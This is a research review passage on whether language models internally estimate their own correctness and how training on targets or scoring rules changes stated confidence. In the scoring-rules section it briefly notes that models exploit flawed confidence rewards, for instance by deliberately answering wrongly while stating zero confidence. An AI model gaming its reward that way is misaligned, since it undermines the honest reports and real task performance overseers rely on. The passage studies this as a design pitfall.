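These results fit two explanations. The model may have an estimate of its own reliability but not report it, which is Miao and Ungar's view. Or the hidden states may only encode the question and answer in great detail, with no estimate until a probe is fitted to labelled examples and learns which details go with mistakes.

The best evidence that models fail to report information they have about their own uncertainty comes from signals that were not fitted to correctness labels. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests two such signals, the variation among 20 sampled answers and the probability that the model gives to its own answer being correct. On the same questions, both separated failures from successes better than a hidden-state probe did, while the model's rating, from 0 to 100, of whether it would know the answer was at chance.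 The rating therefore left out information that the model's other outputs contained.

The small model that answered YES to every logic question is a similar case. Villuri and colleagues found that putting four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. The examples shifted the gap between the YES and NO logits to centre on zero, and largely preserved the ranking of the questions by that gap. The model could therefore use the information in its output without a probe.

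Causal evidence also suggests that models form a confidence estimate and use it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B at the line break right after its answer, before it states its confidence. They kept the question and answer the same but replaced this state with one from another question. Stated confidence fell when the model had been less confident on the other question and rose when it had been more confident. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 of the line break and at layers 30 to 35 of the token just before the rating, which is consistent with the model storing an estimate and retrieving it later. The stored state also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

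This supports the failed-reporting account's claim that the model has an internal estimate, but undermines its claim that the model fails to report it, since stated confidence seems to reflect the estimate fairly faithfully. Much of the shortfall in Gemma's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.71, may therefore come from the estimate itself. A correctness probe that did better would then be using information that the estimate leaves out.

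Probes may be detecting question difficulty. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, fitted probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe could do well by recognising what is hard for any model. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the average failure rate of five other models on a question predicted failure better than any of the probes did.

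The forecasting study shows the same thing less obviously. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered. All ten attempts at a question share the same hidden states at that point, so the probe could only rank questions, not attempts at the same question. The final probe did no better overall, with an AUROC of 0.756.

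When a model writes out full answers, a probe may also be detecting features that are visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter model to write logical conclusions and used two other language models to judge the results. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, which made them easy to spot.

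Difficulty and appearance don't fully explain why hidden states predict correctness. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their test on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, so the other model's success no longer helped predict the answer's correctness. On two sets of factual questions, a model's own hidden states then had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and the advantage grew towards the deeper layers. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage. This fits the idea that whether a model can recall a fact depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares one model's right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot distinguish them. Early in the reasoning, hidden states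 added little to a measure of difficulty when predicting correctness across different questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Only interventions can show whether a model uses the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe on Gemma 2 9B into simpler features and compares the features that matter most to the probe with those that matter most to the model's output. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Most of this probe's important features therefore had little effect on the model's answers, but a minority had a large effect.

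*Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage. Pushing the hidden states in the direction that a probe associated with correct answers made the model endorse its own answer less strongly, without changing accuracy. If the model used this direction as a measure of its confidence, its endorsement should have risen. The direction was also specific to the task, since a probe fitted to school mathematics problems helped little on science questions until the researchers refitted it.

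Fitting to outcomes can account for most of the calibration advantage, and shared difficulty for much of the ranking. A smaller part of the ranking, clearest in factual recall, seems to come from the model's own state. If one version of a language model is trained on hard targets and another on soft targets, the two will mostly fail on the same questions. Probes on both could therefore score equally well by recognising difficult questions, even if one version had lost its model-specific signal. A test on questions where the two versions disagree, or on several answers to the same question, would be more likely to reveal the loss.

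## What training a model to report its confidence changes inside it

Engineers can also train the confidence report directly by giving the model a target or a reward for the number it states. The report could then improve because the model makes better use of information already in its hidden states, or because training adds information to them. Fitting the same correctness probe before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

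### Targets from repeated attempts

A model can be trained to report the share of its attempts at a question that are right, as in the remedy for overconfidence after on-policy distillation. If seven of ten attempts are right, the training text ends with a confidence of 70%. The number is graded, but each token's target is still hard because training puts all the probability on the text "70".

Such a target describes the question rather than a particular attempt to answer it. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that this suits confidence stated before the model answers, and that confidence stated afterwards needs a target that reflects whether that answer is right.

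### Scoring rules

A scoring rule doesn't require an estimate of how often the model succeeds. It rewards each response according to the stated confidence p and whether the answer was right. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is c, the average reward is

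c(2p − p²) + (1 − c)(−p²) = 2cp − p² = c² − (p − c)²

The last term is zero when p = c and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.4, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average reward of −0.09, while stating 0.4 gives 0.16. Each outcome is either right or wrong, but the best stated confidence can lie between 0 and 1 because training averages over many outcomes. The same happens when a classifier trains on randomly drawn votes.

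The best possible reward, c², also increases with c, so the rule favours answers that are more likely to be right. The rule gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as does the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Without the point for a right answer, a model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

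*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different tolerance for risk. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic rule instead, which also favours reporting the true chance but has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. *ConfTuner* (2025) turns the squared error into a supervised loss by averaging it over every confidence number the model could write, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to c.

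Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, so if the model almost never states low confidence, there are few such responses to strengthen. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses supervised fine-tuning first, to change how the model tends to state confidence.

### Graded targets, two answers

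Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on graded confidence targets, but the model's stated confidence did not become graded. To set the targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Before training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.554, lower than that of every probe.

The preregistered plan, which Cacioli filed before measuring the model's baseline, kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time. On new questions, it stated near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

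An exploratory rerun with all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, randomly shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. But the trained model gave nearly all of 1,000 new questions a confidence of either 5% (494 questions) or 95% (498 questions). It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, which implies an ECE of about 18%.

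Most of the targets were already extreme, since the model had answered 963 of the training questions correctly in all ten attempts and 729 in none. The loss may have contributed too, because cross-entropy treats 5, 50 and 95 as unrelated pieces of text. If the model can't tell whether a question is one it always gets right or one it always gets wrong, the loss is lowest when it divides its probability between "5" and "95", not when it writes "50". Cacioli had the model write its most probable text, so even a nearly equal split would come out as one extreme or the other. *ConfTuner*'s loss would be lowest at 50% in this situation.

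After training, the model's reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.774, still below the 0.805 that a probe had reached on the last layer before training. The improvement therefore doesn't require any new information in the hidden states. Training may still have added some, but Cacioli did not probe the hidden states again afterward. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of mistakes.

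### Using a probe's estimates as targets

Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, takes continuous targets from a linear probe on the model's own hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares probe-based targets with counts of right answers. Qwen3-14B answered each trivia question 20 times, reasoning before each answer, and a linear probe used the hidden state just before the answer to estimate whether it would be right. The researchers replaced the confidence stated in each response with the target, then fine-tuned the model's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on the edited text. The table shows results on new questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA, and averages over three other factual datasets.

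| Confidence target | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of attempts that agreed | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe's estimate for the attempt | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The probe's targets worked best, even though they predicted the model's accuracy on further attempts at the training questions less closely than the share of right answers did.

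To find out why, the researchers combined the ranking from one kind of target with the values from the other. Targets with the counts' ranking and the probe's values gave an ECE of 0.233 on the other datasets, no better than ordinary counts. Targets with the probe's ranking and the counts' values gave 0.145. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its hidden states encode about a question, but that it has to memorise any other variation in the counts for each question, which doesn't help with new ones.

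This is indirect evidence that confidence training mainly teaches the model to report information its hidden states already contain. The evidence is indirect because the comparison measures stated confidence, and because the researchers fine-tuned a different version of the model from the one they probed.

### Inside a model trained with a scoring rule

Guo and colleagues examined the model's hidden states. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions and state its confidence, using reinforcement learning with the reward given above. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average stated confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3%, and the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

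The starting ECE looks too low. Average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.52 before training, and the ECE can't be smaller than that difference unless the two figures come from different sets of answers. The final ECE varies between evaluations. It was 0.119 over 2,500 questions from five datasets, and the trained model was about 20 points underconfident on one dataset and 16 points overconfident on another.

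Training also raised the correlation between the model's stated confidence and its share of right answers on repeated attempts at the same questions, from 0.18 to 0.52. When temperature scaling was applied to the original model's stated confidence, 69% of its wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 3% after training. However, the trained model used only seven different confidence values.

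Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had a weak internal signal of confidence, and that training sharpened it. Their evidence comes from three methods, all applied to the model's hidden states at the point where it writes its confidence.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would favour if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues grouped the possible digits into low, middle and high confidence. In the original model, right and wrong answers both ended mainly in the high group. After training, wrong answers with low stated confidence moved to the low group in the late layers, and right answers became less extreme. These shifts show where in the network the new output takes shape. But close to the output, the lens mostly reflects what the model is about to write, so answers chosen for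 their low stated confidence are bound to end in the low group.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, which lets researchers plot the vectors on a plane. In this case, the final-layer states formed a diffuse cloud before training and a smoother arrangement from low to high confidence afterwards. Some of this difference follows from the change in the model's output. The original model stated high confidence for almost everything, so there was little variation in stated confidence for its states to line up with. The trained model writes a wider range of numbers, and the states that produce different numbers have to differ.

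Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the hidden states of two models on the same examples. Let X and Y contain the two sets of states, with one row per example and the average subtracted. In its common linear form, the measure is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. For the original and trained models, it stayed close to 1 at every layer.

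If CKA were exactly 1, a linear probe could recover correctness equally well from either model, and training would have changed only how the model uses its hidden states. A value close to 1 is much weaker evidence of this, because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation and can miss a change in a direction that varies little but matters for confidence. It also ignores any shift shared by all the examples. In this model, stated confidence fell by more than half while CKA stayed near 1 even at the final layer, so CKA evidently missed a change with a large effect on the output. The nearly constant CKA is also hard to reconcile with the reorganisation in the principal-component plots.

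The evidence that a signal existed before training is stronger. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the original model's hidden states just before it answered. The probe flagged 70% of the answers as probably wrong, and 89% of those were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. But they did not fit the same correctness probe before and after confidence training, so the study doesn't show that the signal became clearer. The trained model may have made better use of the signal it already had.

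### A marker for uncertain reasoning steps

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer earned −2 without a marker and 0 with one. If the chance of being right is c, the average reward is 7c − 2 without a marker and 3.5c with one, so writing the marker earns more on average when c is below about 57%. The reward therefore encourages the model to report whether its confidence is below that threshold, rather than give a graded estimate.

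Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may come from formatting, because the original model gave a final answer line in only 59% of its responses and the trained model almost always did. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46% to 82%, and the share of right answers with one rose from about 3% to 36%.

In the model trained to emit the marker, CKA fell steadily through the late layers, unlike in the model trained to state confidence. The two models' weights had changed by similar amounts and in similar places, so more training alone doesn't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that the marker required a new internal state. The late layers may instead have changed because the model had to learn to interrupt its reasoning with an unfamiliar string, whereas a confidence number always comes in the same place and uses familiar digits.

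After marker training, a probe on hidden states near the first marker predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.738 at layer 16 and 0.614 at the first layer tested. Comparing this with the original model would have been almost meaningless, because only three of that model's 133 development-set responses with a marker were right.

### Predicting accuracy or consistency

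In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked what kind of information a model uses after it has been trained to predict its own accuracy. They gave ten language models multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, a model had to predict its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option.

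They compared these predictions with another quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and only 0.01 if it is wrong. Confident mistakes therefore reveal which of the two quantities a model's predictions follow.

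Yax and colleagues put a linear layer on the hidden states and trained it together with small added weights inside the network. They call this layer a probe, but the added weights let the hidden states change to suit the task. They tried one version at the end of the network and another in the middle. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and true accuracy, then how much more closely the predictions correlated with true accuracy than with consistency. A negative number means the predictions correlated more closely with consistency.

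| Measure on new topics | End of network | Middle of network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true accuracy | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy minus consistency, academic subjects and medicine | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy minus consistency, arithmetic | +0.27 | +0.02 |

On academic subjects and medicine, the predictions at both positions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though accuracy was the training target. One model's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

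Arithmetic was different, probably because the new questions closely resembled the training ones. The test set contained easy multiplications, and the training set contained harder multiplications along with easy additions and subtractions. A model could therefore learn which kinds of problem it usually gets wrong. When the researchers tested the same models on academic subjects and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. During training on those subjects, the models first learned to follow consistency and later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this later learning did not carry over to new topics.

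The middle version still followed consistency, so that result doesn't depend on reading information close to the output. On arithmetic, it lost nearly all of the preference for true accuracy, which Yax and colleagues take as a sign that tracking accuracy may need information from later layers. Half a network could also have too few layers to compute which kinds of question the model gets wrong, even if the necessary information is present earlier. The researchers doubled the capacity of the added weights in each remaining layer, but this doesn't replace the missing computation steps.

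The study can't show how much training improved the hidden states, because its baseline before training was the model's stated confidence, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. A probe on the frozen original network might have done much better. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fits new frozen probes after training hidden states to predict correctness, but its main comparisons are with other confidence signals, not with probes on the original model.

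If trained confidence mostly follows consistency on unfamiliar topics, it will be too high when the model repeats the same mistake. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found this on multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method tested, including 0.67 for the hidden-state probe.
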